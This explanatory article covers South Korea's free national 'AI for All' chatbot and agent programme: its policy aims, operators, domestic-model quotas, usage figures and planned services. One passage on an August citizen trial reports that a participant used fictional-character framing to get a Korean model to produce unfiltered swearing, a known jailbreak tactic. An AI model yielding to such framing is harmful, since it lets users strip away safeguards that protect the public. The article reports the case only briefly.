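# South Korea's AI for All: the rollout of a free national AI service and its reception as a model for other governments

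## What AI for All is and why South Korea started it

AI for All (모두의 AI, *Modu-ui AI*) is a South Korean government programme that will give everyone in the country free use of an AI chatbot and of software that finds public services and applies for them on a person's behalf. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs it under Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon. Three groups of companies have developed the services, one led by the telephone carrier SK Telecom, one by its fellow carrier KT, and one by Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk. As of 6 December 2026, all three services are due to open to the public on 15 December. When the ministry confirmed that date on 2 December, each company was still doing its final review, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

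Some English-language reports call the programme "AI for Everyone". Since 2 December, AI for All has also been the shared brand of the three services: SK Telecom's A.All (에이닷올), Kakao's TokTok Baksa (톡톡박사, roughly "Dr TokTok") and KT's Ieum Cube (이음큐브). *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026) reported that each service will show both its own name and the shared brand on screen.

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, answers questions and drafts text in conversation but takes no action elsewhere. Ministry officials had this kind of service in mind when they briefed bidders on 21 July, for everyday questions, information search and help with documents. An agent carries out the task itself, for example by applying for a welfare benefit instead of only explaining it. According to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, officials want the public-service agent to work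 out which services a person needs, alert them in advance, check whether they qualify and then file the application.

Chatbots and agents both run on a large language model, a program that learns to produce language from very large amounts of text. The programme's rules require domestic models for at least half of each service. A model counts as domestic only if a Korean company developed it and it meets the independence criteria of a separate government project to develop Korean models, for instance because the company trained it from scratch.

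### From policy task to launch date

The idea is older than the 2026 call for proposals. President Lee Jae Myung's government put the groundwork for AI for All on its list of 123 policy tasks in September 2025, under the heading of making South Korea the country that uses AI best, as 김 (2026), in *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, sets out. Little of it was visible to the public until the following summer, and then the dates came quickly:

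- **13 July 2026.** The ministry opens the call for proposals, with a deadline of 11 August, according to Mahoning Matters' *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026).
- **18 August.** The ministry announces that six bids have come in, as 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*, reported.
- **28 August.** It selects the bids of SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, in the account by 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*.
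- **4 September.** The project has its formal kickoff.
- **October.** The operators run a closed beta, a trial of the unfinished service with a limited group of invited users. The July plan had put the beta in late September.
- **2 December.** The ministry confirms the shared brand and the launch date.
- **15 December.** Planned public launch of all three services.

That puts the launch about five months after the call and under sixteen weeks after the selection. Lee Jong-geun, an official in the ministry's AI policy division, conceded at the July briefing that the schedule was tight, but said the operators would build services on existing models, which takes less time than developing a model.

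The ministry ran a public contest for a brand name and slogan from 26 October to 6 November, with 5.5 million won in prizes for six winning entries (김, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 이름 국민이 짓는다…과기정통부, 공모전 개최*). The government and the companies then considered several candidates, and all three companies preferred the project's existing name.

### The government's three reasons

Officials have defended the programme by citing equal access, dependence on foreign companies and demand for Korean AI. Each reason could justify some kind of public spending on AI, but they don't all justify the same kind.

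The case for equal access is that a person's income should not decide whether they can use AI. Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, told bidders on 21 July that the whole population should be able to use AI as freely as it uses arithmetic or Hangul, the Korean alphabet, according to 김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것*. A week earlier, Bae had described an "AI basic society" in which everybody shares the benefits and argued that infrastructure alone does not make a country an AI power, according to 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]'모두의 AI' 프로젝트 본격화…연내 무료 AI 챗봇 서비스 나온다*. The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026) traces the programme to a statement Bae made in May, when Samsung's union was preparing to strike over how to divide AI-driven profits. Bae said the gains from AI must reach the wider public.

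Most Koreans who use AI already pay nothing for it, but the state would offer a free service without usage limits. Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* on the government's own news site, notes long-standing criticism of the strict limits on the free versions of foreign services. Quality also matters, because a free service that is clearly weaker than a paid one leaves the gap between those who pay and everyone else roughly where it was. Official descriptions of the quality vary a little. The figure on 1 December was 90% of the performance of paid versions, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*, and a day later Bae described the services as on a par with those of global companies.

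Gong argued that the United States and China treat AI as a strategic asset, and that a country which relies too heavily on foreign services risks restrictions on them or higher prices. Koh adds that a foreign company could simply end a service. The people most exposed would be those who pay nothing now, about 21 million by the government's estimate, and Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, report that the programme is aimed mainly at them. The officials describe these as future risks, rather than things foreign companies have already done to Korean users. The programme would protect against them only partly, since the rules let foreign models make up as much as a fifth of each service.

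The third reason is to help South Korea's AI industry grow. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief policy secretary, wrote on Facebook on 21 July that free domestic services would draw people to Korean platforms, where "demand and data" could accumulate until the home market grew by itself, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). Kim and Han describe a loop in which more users lead to better Korean models. The Next Web calls the programme "a sovereign AI play disguised as a public service", because the quota for domestic models guarantees Korean developers a market.

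The government could provide equal access by buying everyone a ChatGPT subscription, but the other two aims call for Korean models. Insurance has some value even if few people use the Korean services in ordinary times, provided they work and could grow quickly in an emergency. The industrial argument fails without users, because no demand or data would accumulate. Bae has accepted that attracting users is hard. He said in July that people will leave foreign services they already pay for only if the Korean ones are "even better".

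It is also unsettled whether free provision is the right tool. On 1 December President Lee spoke against giving the services away and proposed a data dividend, a financial reward for people who use domestic AI. Bae nevertheless said the next day that the services would be free. The government is now considering both a data dividend and vouchers, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026).

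### How many Koreans already use AI

The services will open in a market that foreign companies dominate. The usual figures for its size come from several different measurements, which reports tend to mix together. The estimate of users and paying users comes from the ministry's bidding documents, as relayed by The Next Web. The market research firm WiseApp Retail released the counts for individual apps on 20 May 2026, as Financial News' *"One in Two People Use It"... Claude Rises Fast Amid ChatGPT's Dominance* (2026) reported. The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Battleground* gives the same counts and an older ministry survey. The most recent figures come from a poll commissioned by the news site iNews24 and reported by 안 and 최 (2026), in *[아이!써치] ①챗GPT 61%·제미나이 59% '접전'⋯46% "이젠 검색엔진 덜 쓴다*.

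| Measure | Figure | Origin and date |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users of generative AI | 44.5% of the population, about 23 million | Science ministry bidding documents, July 2026 |
| People who pay for AI services | 1.8 million | Science ministry bidding documents, July 2026 |
| Monthly active users of ChatGPT | 23.45 million | WiseApp Retail, April 2026 |
| Monthly active users of Gemini | 8.45 million | WiseApp Retail, April 2026 |
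| Monthly active users of Claude | 2.41 million | WiseApp Retail, April 2026 |
| Most-used service, adults aged 19 to 69 | ChatGPT 68.1%, Gemini 13.8% | Science ministry survey of 2,500 people, fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Services in current use, adults (several answers allowed) | ChatGPT 61%, Gemini 59%, Claude 14%, SK Telecom's A. 12% | iNews24 and Agendabook, 802 people, 16–17 October 2026 |

Generative AI here means AI that produces text, images or other content, and monthly active users are people who use a service at least once in a given month. Kim and Han round the number of paying users up to about 2 million. Neither they nor The Next Web names the survey behind the totals for users and paying users, so those two figures can be traced only to the ministry's documents.

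The table shows more people using ChatGPT alone (23.45 million) than using generative AI of any kind (about 23 million). This is probably because the ministry's figure applies a percentage of regular users to the whole population, while WiseApp Retail estimates how many people opened a particular app in a given month. The three app figures can't be added together because many people use more than one app. The measurements support a rough estimate that half the country uses generative AI and about one in twelve of those users pays for it.

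Other surveys give much higher rates of use. S&P Global (2026) found that 79% of online adults in South Korea use AI tools, nearly double the share in 2024, and only 7% of respondents in the October poll had never used generative AI. Both surveys cover only people who are already online, so they leave out many of the people to whom a public service would matter most. The ministry's 44.5% is a better starting point for estimating how many people the programme could newly reach, and it implies that more than half the population does not use generative AI regularly.

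All of these sources show dependence on foreign companies. In June, Park (2026) wrote in *Foreign AI apps dominate South Korea's market as homegrown services remain absent* that Korean services were virtually nonexistent in a market that ranks second in the world by sales. That was a little too strong, at least by October, when 12% of poll respondents said they used A., SK Telecom's existing assistant. Gemini was almost level with ChatGPT in the October poll, but far behind it in the ministry's survey from late 2025. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, many Koreans seem to have taken up a second chatbot within a year, which is mildly encouraging for the planned launch of three more, although Gemini has Google behind it.

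### One agent for every citizen, and an end date

The December launch is the first stage of a larger plan. Gong gave the aim for 2027 as "one agent per person". The Express Tribune's examples go well beyond government paperwork and include managing assets, supporting study and planning for retirement. Bae gave a looser timeline, promising agents for the whole population from 2027 onwards, according to 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*. So 2027 is best read as the year personal agents start to appear rather than a deadline for everyone to have one.

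Reports give the programme's final year as either 2028 or 2030, but the evidence favours 2030. The Next Web takes that year from the bidding documents. The ministry also told bidders in July that infrastructure support would last five years, and *통신3사에 카카오·이스트소프트까지···'모두의 AI' 출사표* (박, 2026) gave the same term in August. Counting 2026 as the first year, five years of support would end in 2030.

The five-year term applies to the government's support, but no operator is guaranteed support for the full term. Lee Jong-geun said in July that the ministry might use its annual reviews to replace an operator with very few users. Kim and Han also report that the government plans to withdraw support gradually once the services have their own users and revenue.

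## The three operators and the Korean models behind them

The operators are building AI for All on language models that Korean companies had already developed, several of them in a separate state project. The quality of the services therefore depends heavily on which companies the ministry picked and which models its rules allow.

### What the call for proposals demanded

Mahoning Matters reported that the ministry sought two or three companies with experience serving the public directly. Besides the general chatbot and the public-service agent, each bidder had to propose specialised agents that drew on its strengths. Essential features had to be free and unlimited, so companies could plan advertising or charges only for specialised and advanced features.

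안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, reported the terms that officials explained on 21 July at a briefing with NIPA, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which helps the ministry run the programme. Bidders had to launch a distinct AI for All service, but they could link it to an existing one and offer it as an app, a website or something else. Adding a few AI functions to a platform they already ran would not qualify. Kakao's plan is fairly close to that, since people will use the service in KakaoTalk without installing anything new.

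Bidders did not need their own language model. They could pay for access to another company's model, use an openly released one, or negotiate permission to use one.

### How much of each service must be Korean

Most reports put the minimum share of domestic models at 50%, and one puts it at 80%. The two figures describe different parts of the same rule:

- **At least 50%** must come from Korean models that meet the independence criteria of the state's foundation-model project.
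- **At least 30%** must come from Korean models developed by companies other than the operator, which the ministry wants in order to keep several Korean developers in business.
- **The rest, up to 20%,** may come from foreign models, but only for functions that Korean models cannot easily provide. The officials' examples were difficult reasoning and multimodal work, which combines text with images or sound.

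The first two add up to the 80% that *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* (박, 2026) attributes to the call guide, the ministry's document for bidders. The guide also limits foreign models to the necessary minimum, so an operator can't use them freely for the remaining 20%. Bids with a higher domestic share earned more points.

One answer at the briefing makes the 80% minimum less certain. Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official, said a bidder with no model of its own could take 50% from another Korean company and would then "naturally" meet the 30% condition too. Taken literally, his answer would let the same usage satisfy both conditions, lowering the minimum to 50%. The guide should carry more weight than a spoken answer, so 80% is the better single figure for how much each service must rely on Korean models.

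Reports also differ on what the percentage is a share of. Mahoning Matters refers to half "of the system". *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) applies the 50% to the models used and the 30% to model usage. Lee said more precisely that the ministry was considering counting output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces.

This choice matters because a foreign model that read a long document and returned a one-word verdict would barely count toward the limit, while one that wrote long answers to hard questions would use up the allowance quickly. If a Korean model answers in 500 tokens, the length Nam assumes in an estimate of computing needs, and a foreign model uses 5,000 on a difficult problem, the operator could send only about one question in forty abroad before reaching the 20% limit. The limit would therefore most restrict difficult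 reasoning, which is where the operators most need help and is one of the officials' own examples of permitted foreign use.

The test for what counts as domestic looks softer. Lee said a model could qualify even if its developer had lost in the foundation-model project, provided the company judged that the model met the criteria. The company that benefits from this judgement would therefore make it, at least initially.

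### From six bids to three

Lee had expected about ten bids, possibly more, but six arrived. *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은* (남, 2026) describes them. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT each led a large group. ESTsoft, known in South Korea for its AlTools utilities and AlYac antivirus program, led a smaller one that included the cloud company Megazone and the Korea Productivity Center. Genon and MKD bid alone. Genon already ran a portal of AI services called XENA, which it said it could convert quickly. MKD offered a platform for automating office work that it already sold to businesses.

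The most notable absentee was Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's leading search engine. In early August, Naver Cloud and the carrier LG Uplus were each recruiting partners for their own bids, according to 박 (2026), in *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열*. Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* reported that Naver Cloud then stayed out and the LG companies joined Kakao.

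The ministry and NIPA first checked that each bidder was eligible, then assessed the written proposals and finally heard presentations. 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*, gives the weights for the presentations:

| What the evaluators scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Accessibility and plans for attracting users | 50 |
| Quality, stability and security | 30 |
| Contribution to the Korean AI industry | 20 |

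Half the points went to reach, while answer quality, stability and security together counted for 30. That suited companies with millions of existing customers. KT's group claimed more than 60 million users across its members' services, a figure that exceeds South Korea's population and so must count many people more than once. Genon and MKD had no comparable user base.

The weights follow from the ministry's view of quality. Lee said that the performance people notice matters more than benchmark results, and that user numbers will show whether a service is good because people will not use a weak one. User numbers are a reasonable way to judge a service after launch, but they are less useful for choosing operators beforehand, because a company that already has customers can get many people to try a mediocre chatbot at least once.

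On 28 August the ministry named the three winners without publishing their scores. Kim Kyung-man, who heads its AI policy office, explained why at the kickoff on 4 September, in answers recorded by 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토" [일문일답]*. He said the ministry had to consider the companies' wishes, and he doubted it would be right to expose the losing bidders' scores. He added that the call guide had set out the criteria and that the three winners had scored almost the same.

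The concern for the losers is fair, but the ministry could have addressed it by publishing only the winners' scores. The public also had an interest in the ranking, because the July plan would have given the top-ranked of the three operators twice as many state-funded processors as each of the others. The ministry had also just shown that it could publish scores, releasing category scores for the foundation-model project in August after complaints about a "blind evaluation", according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026).

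### Who is in each group, and which models they use

The table combines the partner lists that 남 published in August with the models the operators named later. 김 (2026), in *[현장] '모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은*, reported SK Telecom's and Kakao's model choices from the September kickoff. For KT, Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the start-up Upstage, confirmed in October that people would be using his company's Solar model, according to 안 (2026), in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*.

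| Operator | Partners in the bid | Main partners | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 19 | Goodoc (healthcare), Tmap Mobility (navigation), Liner (AI search), Nota, Shinhan Card, Hana Card, Habit Factory | Its own A.X K2, combined with models from Upstage, LG AI Research (K-EXAONE) and Motif Technologies |
| Kakao | 14 | LG Uplus, LG AI Research, LG Electronics, LG CNS, Seoul National University Hospital, Shinhan Bank, Lunit (medical AI), FuriosaAI (AI chips) | Its own Kanana and LG AI Research's K-EXAONE |
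| KT | 16 | Daum (web portal), Upstage, Motif Technologies, NC AI, Saltlux, Rebellions (AI chips), EBS (educational broadcaster), Musinsa (fashion retail), Zigbang (property) | Upstage's Solar and Motif's models, among others |

SK Telecom's alliance has 31 companies and institutions, counting those that signed looser agreements. KT's group includes NC AI and Saltlux, which both develop AI, but the service doesn't necessarily run on their models.

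Each of the programme's three groups includes one of the country's three big telephone carriers, with LG Uplus in Kakao's group. Bidders also had a reason to include a Korean AI chip maker, since a NIPA official told them in July that doing so could earn extra points for contribution to the industry.

The three operators share many of their models. SK Telecom and Kakao both use K-EXAONE, while SK Telecom and KT both use models from Upstage and Motif. The 30% condition made this overlap likely, because each operator has to use other companies' Korean models and only a handful are worth using. As a result, the three services draw on about five families of models between them. They may answer ordinary questions in rather similar ways, and competition between them will probably depend on the products built around the models. A serious fault in K-EXAONE would also affect two of the services.

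The operators do not appear to have published the actual proportions. A service that ran mostly on K-EXAONE and occasionally on Kanana would be quite different from one that did the reverse, but both could satisfy the rule. 남 cites analysts who expected that combining several models would burden the operators with extra technical work, since they have to integrate the models and keep them running together.

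### The state project that developed the models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many products. South Korea is developing national ones through a knockout contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which began a year before the call for AI for All. Fifteen consortia applied in July 2025, and the ministry planned to judge them on performance, openness and effect on the wider industry until two finalists remained in 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI, and began supporting them from a budget of 200 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG*.

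KT and Kakao also competed to join the project but lost at the presentation stage. Both now use the project's models as AI for All operators. SK Telecom, the third operator, is the only company to have succeeded in both contests.

By August 2026 four teams were left: LG AI Research, Upstage, SK Telecom and Motif Technologies, which had joined later. On 18 August, the day it announced the six bids for AI for All, the ministry eliminated Motif and moved the other three to the next stage, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026).

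All three surviving teams supply models to AI for All, which is the most direct link between the two programmes. Bae presented this link as deliberate, promising in July to use the project's achievements to create "services capable of competing with foreign AI", Edaily reported. Nam quotes an official at an AI company who thought the tight timetable was feasible because firms had already been developing chatbots on their own models.

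The two programmes also partly conflict. The contest cuts the number of state-backed developers at each stage, but AI for All requires every operator to use more than one company's models. Eliminated developers can carry on, and two of the services use models from Motif, which was eliminated. But if companies fall behind once they lose state support, the operators will have fewer good models to fill the 30%.

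### What 200 citizens made of the models

Before the August decision, the ministry and NIPA asked members of the public to try the four teams' models. The trial ran from 8 to 11 August, according to 이 (2026) in *국가대표 AI 먼저 써 봤더니..."취지 환영, 이용 유인·안전성은 과제"*. More than 480 people applied within a day, and the organisers picked 200 at random within quotas for sex and age. Participants used the models on a computer, with a government guide to suggested prompts, and scored them out of five. They tested only text, not functions such as image and video generation. The ministry then considered their scores alongside benchmark results and expert assessments.

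Participants liked being able to try Korean models before their commercial release. One, who seldom used ChatGPT or similar services, gave the highest marks to the model that had the most convenient interface and organised information most clearly. The same person found it hard to tell what each model was particularly good at, and said people would need a stronger reason to keep using Korean AI.

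Another had expected good creative writing in Korean and was disappointed. This matters because the operators claim better Korean as one of their advantages over foreign services. There was also a safety problem. A participant asked a model to help create a fictional character, steered the conversation towards violence and abusive language, and got unfiltered swearing in return. Framing a forbidden request as fiction is one of the oldest ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards, so a model about to go into a public service should have resisted it.

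Participants also criticised the trial itself. Some of the suggested prompts required them to find and prepare their own material first. The guide listed detailed points to consider, but participants were asked to give only one overall score. Some people outside the panel questioned whether the selection had been fair. The ministry answered that the quotas and random selection made the panel representative, and that participants had signed forms allowing it to discard the scores of anyone with a conflict of interest.

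If scores varied by about one point from person to person, an average from 200 people would be accurate to within roughly 0.14 of a point, which is enough to separate a clearly better model from a clearly worse one. But a single score can't explain why one model did better, and some participants' scores evidently reflected the interface as much as the model. The panel rated only Korean models, so its scores could help the ministry choose among them but couldn't show how they compare with ChatGPT or Gemini. The complaints come from a few individuals, so they show that certain faults exist but not how common they are.

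### How the models compare with foreign ones

No independent benchmark from autumn 2026 appears to compare the models in AI for All with the leading foreign ones. The available evidence consists of official claims and the opinions of people in the industry.

송 reported an official figure that the Korean models reach 90% of the performance of paid versions, but this means little unless we know which test and which paid product were used. If a paid foreign model answered 95% of questions correctly, a Korean model with 90% of that score would answer 85.5% correctly. Its error rate would be 14.5% instead of 5%, so a user would notice nearly three times as many mistakes. On a very hard test, where the scores might be 40% and 36%, hardly anyone would notice the difference.

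People in the industry were less confident in late summer. When the ministry chose the operators, Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, cited benchmark results and the citizens' evaluation and said the models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones. He thought the most important question was whether the operators could improve them by December. In September, the columnist 이 (2026), who defends the foundation-model project in *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유*, wrote that critics ask why Korea should develop its own models when American ones perform better and openly released Chinese ones cost less.

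Kakao, one of the operators, largely accepted the point about performance. Kim Se-woong, a Kakao vice-president, said at the kickoff that it might be hard to beat the big American companies' AI tools on pure performance for now. He said Kakao would keep trying to catch up technically, but its priority for this year and next was to make an AI that people find convenient in daily life, which depends on agents, platforms and services as well as the model. His admission is more credible than the official figure because it goes against Kakao's interest, but it was three months old by December and the models may have improved since.

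SK Telecom's Kim Ji-hoon pointed to telephone calls and text messages as a way to reach people who struggle with apps. KT's Lee Jin-hyung thought that general conversation and search would not be enough to attract users, and said his group would combine its AI with Daum's search engine to give more accurate, up-to-date information about South Korea. SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, argued that Korean AI now works well enough not to inconvenience people, and that it understands the country's language, habits and institutions better than foreign services do.

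This reply is strongest where an operator has access that foreign companies lack, such as a connection to government records. A somewhat weaker model that can obtain a certificate is more useful for that job than a stronger one that can only explain how to apply. The reply is weaker for the everyday questions that make up much of what people ask a chatbot, because foreign services are easy to reach and the quality of the answer matters most. The August trial also gives some reason to doubt the claim about language.

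Convenience can't fully make up for weak performance, even for errands, because an agent that misunderstands a request may file the wrong application. Operators also have a financial reason to prefer smaller models, which respond faster and serve more people on each processor. Nam notes that smaller models may struggle with complex questions and with the public-service tasks the government wants. SK Telecom could face a stark choice between its earlier A.X K1, which has 500 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and its lighter model, which has 7 billion. An operator that saves money by sending most requests to a small model could therefore offer a noticeably worse service than its best model would suggest.

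## What a citizen can do with each service

All three services will open mainly as chatbots. They differ most in how people reach them: by telephone at SK Telecom, inside KakaoTalk at Kakao, and through a web portal, an app and television at KT. In *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*, 유 (2026) reported in October that all three operators eventually want their services to complete tasks as well as answer questions. They have promised functions such as certificates, hospital appointments and payments, but most of these have no confirmed date.

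The table sorts the main functions by their status shortly before launch. It draws mostly on 김's report of the ministry's 2 December announcement and on 최 and 윤's (2026) survey of the three services, *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*, published on 26 November.

| Function | Operator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | All three | Launch feature |
| Asking the AI by phone call or text message | SK Telecom | Launch feature |
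| Chatting with a character in KakaoTalk | Kakao | Launch feature |
| Property and shopping information | KT | Launch feature |
| Use on a television | KT | In the launch announcement, exact start unclear |
| 83 kinds of certificate | SK Telecom | In development, no date |
| Hospital booking | SK Telecom | In development, no date |
| Calls by the AI to shops and offices | SK Telecom | Plan, no date |
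| Shopping, booking and payment in one chat | Kakao | Goal, no date |
| Marketplace for outside agents | Kakao | Plan, no date |
| One login for KT's service and its partners | KT | First half of 2027 |
| Rail booking and benefit alerts | NIPA, for the whole programme | From 2027 |

The public-service agent is missing from the table because its status is unclear. Under the July terms, recorded by 안, the operators had to release it with the chatbot in December. Officials wanted it to file applications as well as explain services. By late November, however, NIPA planned to wait until 2027 to add agents for benefit information and for tickets on KTX, the high-speed railway, because of worries about agents' side effects. The December version will therefore probably explain public services and direct people to them, but handle little of the application process.

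NIPA also plans to connect agents from existing public-sector AI projects next year and to open the platform to outside developers. Some AI for All services may therefore eventually come from companies outside the three groups.

### SK Telecom's A.All

People will be able to use A.All by calling or texting a designated number, without installing anything. Callers will speak their requests to the AI. SK Telecom also plans an app and a website, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*, but it is relying on the telephone to reach older people and others with little AI experience. Calling should work well for short questions, but it will work less well for anything a person needs to look at, since a caller can't skim a spoken answer or compare ten hospitals on a list.

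SKT's August plan started with the chatbot, which would offer conversation, search, summaries, scheduling, and document and image analysis. Certificates, applications, bookings and payments would come later, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산*. The plan also included help with job hunting and running a small business, according to 박 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] "증명서 떼고 병원 예약"...SKT, 국민 AI 서비스 10월 공개*.

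SK Telecom may have brought part of the later stage forward. Kim Ji-hoon, who heads its AI business, said in a September interview that the company had to prepare a chatbot, a public-service assistant and "a few" working agent functions by the end of the year. He did not name the functions (서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"*).

SK Telecom wants A.All to issue 83 kinds of certificates by connecting Government24, the state's online portal for documents and applications, with PASS, the identity check run by the three carriers. On 26 November, 최 and 윤 described this function as still in development, and described hospital booking and medical information based on a person's health records in similar terms. For A.All, 김's report of the launch announcement mentions only access by phone and text. A caller on 15 December can therefore expect answers, but may not be able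 to get a certificate or book an appointment.

SK Telecom also wants the AI to make phone calls. In a prototype built with its healthcare partner Goodoc, the user looks for a hospital that is open at night, and the AI then phones the hospital to ask how many people are waiting, which is hard to find out through a web search. The prototype only asked for information and did not book appointments. Booking errors can do more harm than the wasted trip caused by a misheard queue length, because they can leave a patient without an appointment and a clinic with an empty slot.

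Many places have no API, an interface through which one computer system can send requests to another. SK Telecom is considering having the AI phone restaurants and institutions without one. A small restaurant could then take bookings from A.All without changing how it works. But someone at the restaurant has to answer and be willing to talk to a machine, and a call doesn't automatically give both sides the same written record of the date and time.

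### Kakao's TokTok Baksa

TokTok Baksa runs inside KakaoTalk, which about 48 million people use. Kakao has said users won't need to learn a new interface (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). According to the December announcement, they will chat with a character called Boksimi (복심이), which can answer questions and help them keep track of errands and apply for things.

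The announcement doesn't specify whether "apply" means opening the right web page, filing a completed form, or something in between. Kakao's own descriptions have been about goals. *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표* (변, 2026) reports that Kakao told its if(kakao) conference in October that the service would connect requests to search, look-up and booking. In late November, the goal was a single chat window for finding information, applying for public services, shopping, booking and paying. None of these statements commits Kakao to having any particular transaction ready on 15 December.

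For the longer term, Kakao is relying on PlayMCP, its platform for connecting AI to outside services through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Roughly, an outside company describes what its tool does and what information it needs, and the AI can then use the tool during a conversation. For example, a clinic-booking company might offer a tool that finds available appointments for a given medical specialty and date. The AI would ask the user for those two details, send them to the tool and show the results in the chat.

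Kakao plans to build a marketplace on this basis, where other companies and developers can offer complete agents, and to connect specialised agents for jobs, finance and health. The service could then grow much faster than if Kakao built every function itself, but people would depend on companies they may never have heard of, and Kakao would have to decide which ones to admit.

KakaoTalk works well for reaching people who already use it, but it doesn't help those without a smartphone. Kakao's partners are meant to fill some of that gap. LG Uplus is to extend the service to telephone calls, and LG Electronics to household appliances. LG CNS is to help connect it to public data and government systems, which it would need for citizens to actually apply for public services through it.

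### KT's Ieum Cube

KT planned its general service as an app and a website, according to Financial News' *KT says it will bring AI into everyday life nationwide* (2026). It is also adding access through the Daum portal and Genie TV, its internet television service. At launch, people will log in with a Daum account.

KT has been clearer than the others that its service will start small. In October it said the initial service would focus on understanding questions and answering them suitably, on subjects such as weather, shares and well-known people, according to 안. The closed beta also covered government policy, car comparisons and property, and the property company Zigbang supplied information on apartment complexes and prices. KT plans to connect more of its partners' services after the launch.

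For public services, a person can ask about a support scheme and get an explanation of who qualifies and what it offers, followed by a link to Government24 or another official page. Lee Kyung-nam, who runs search at Daum, said the service would avoid entering people's identifying information where possible. It would provide the form and explain how to complete it, according to 안 (2026), in *"여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥 [종합]*. This would help people who have never heard of a benefit more than people who know about it but can't manage the form.

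Under the later plan, if a user asked for help with a trip, for example, the AI would find somewhere to stay that suited their tastes and dates, take them through to the booking, add it to their calendar and remind them about it. To do this across several companies, the service needs access to the user's account at each one. KT plans to introduce OAuth in the first half of 2027. This standard lets people authorise one service to use their account at another without sharing their password, and KT wants to use it to give users a single login for Ieum Cube and all its partners.

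KT also wants to put the AI inside its partners' own sites, under a plan called "Ieum Inside". Someone looking at flats on Zigbang, clothes on Musinsa or computers on the price-comparison site Danawa could then consult the AI there without opening Ieum Cube. Education partners include the broadcaster EBS and Mathpresso, and the AI should work the same way across app, web and television (안, 2026, *KT 컨소시엄, 모두의 AI 프로젝트 '이음' 공개*). KT plans to add help with farming and starting a business later.

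This plan helpfully reaches people when they have a question. It also raises a question of neutrality, because several of these partners make money when people buy or rent through them. Someone who asks a publicly supported AI which flat or jacket is the best value will reasonably expect it to consider more than the partner's own listings.

### Getting a certificate by telephone

SK Telecom's certificate function is the best example of what an agent would add, though it may not be ready at launch. Suppose a 74-year-old woman needs proof of her registered address for her bank and calls A.All. She could get the certificate in a single call, but this is an inference from SK Telecom's plans. The company has announced the telephone service and the certificate function, and has said people will be able to request applications by phone. In the table, "documented" refers to what the company intends,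 since nobody outside the trials has used the finished function.

| Step | Documented | Inferred | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | She calls a number and the AI answers | The AI asks what the document is for and confirms the type | It chooses the wrong document |
| **Identity check** | The function uses PASS | She approves a request on her phone during the call | She lacks the app, or the line is in someone else's name |
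| **Link to Government24** | The function connects to Government24 | The AI sends her confirmed identity and the details of the document | The connection is missing, out of service or rejects the request |
| **Result** | Government24 issues the certificate | She receives an electronic copy through a link or an app | She can't open it, or the bank wants paper |

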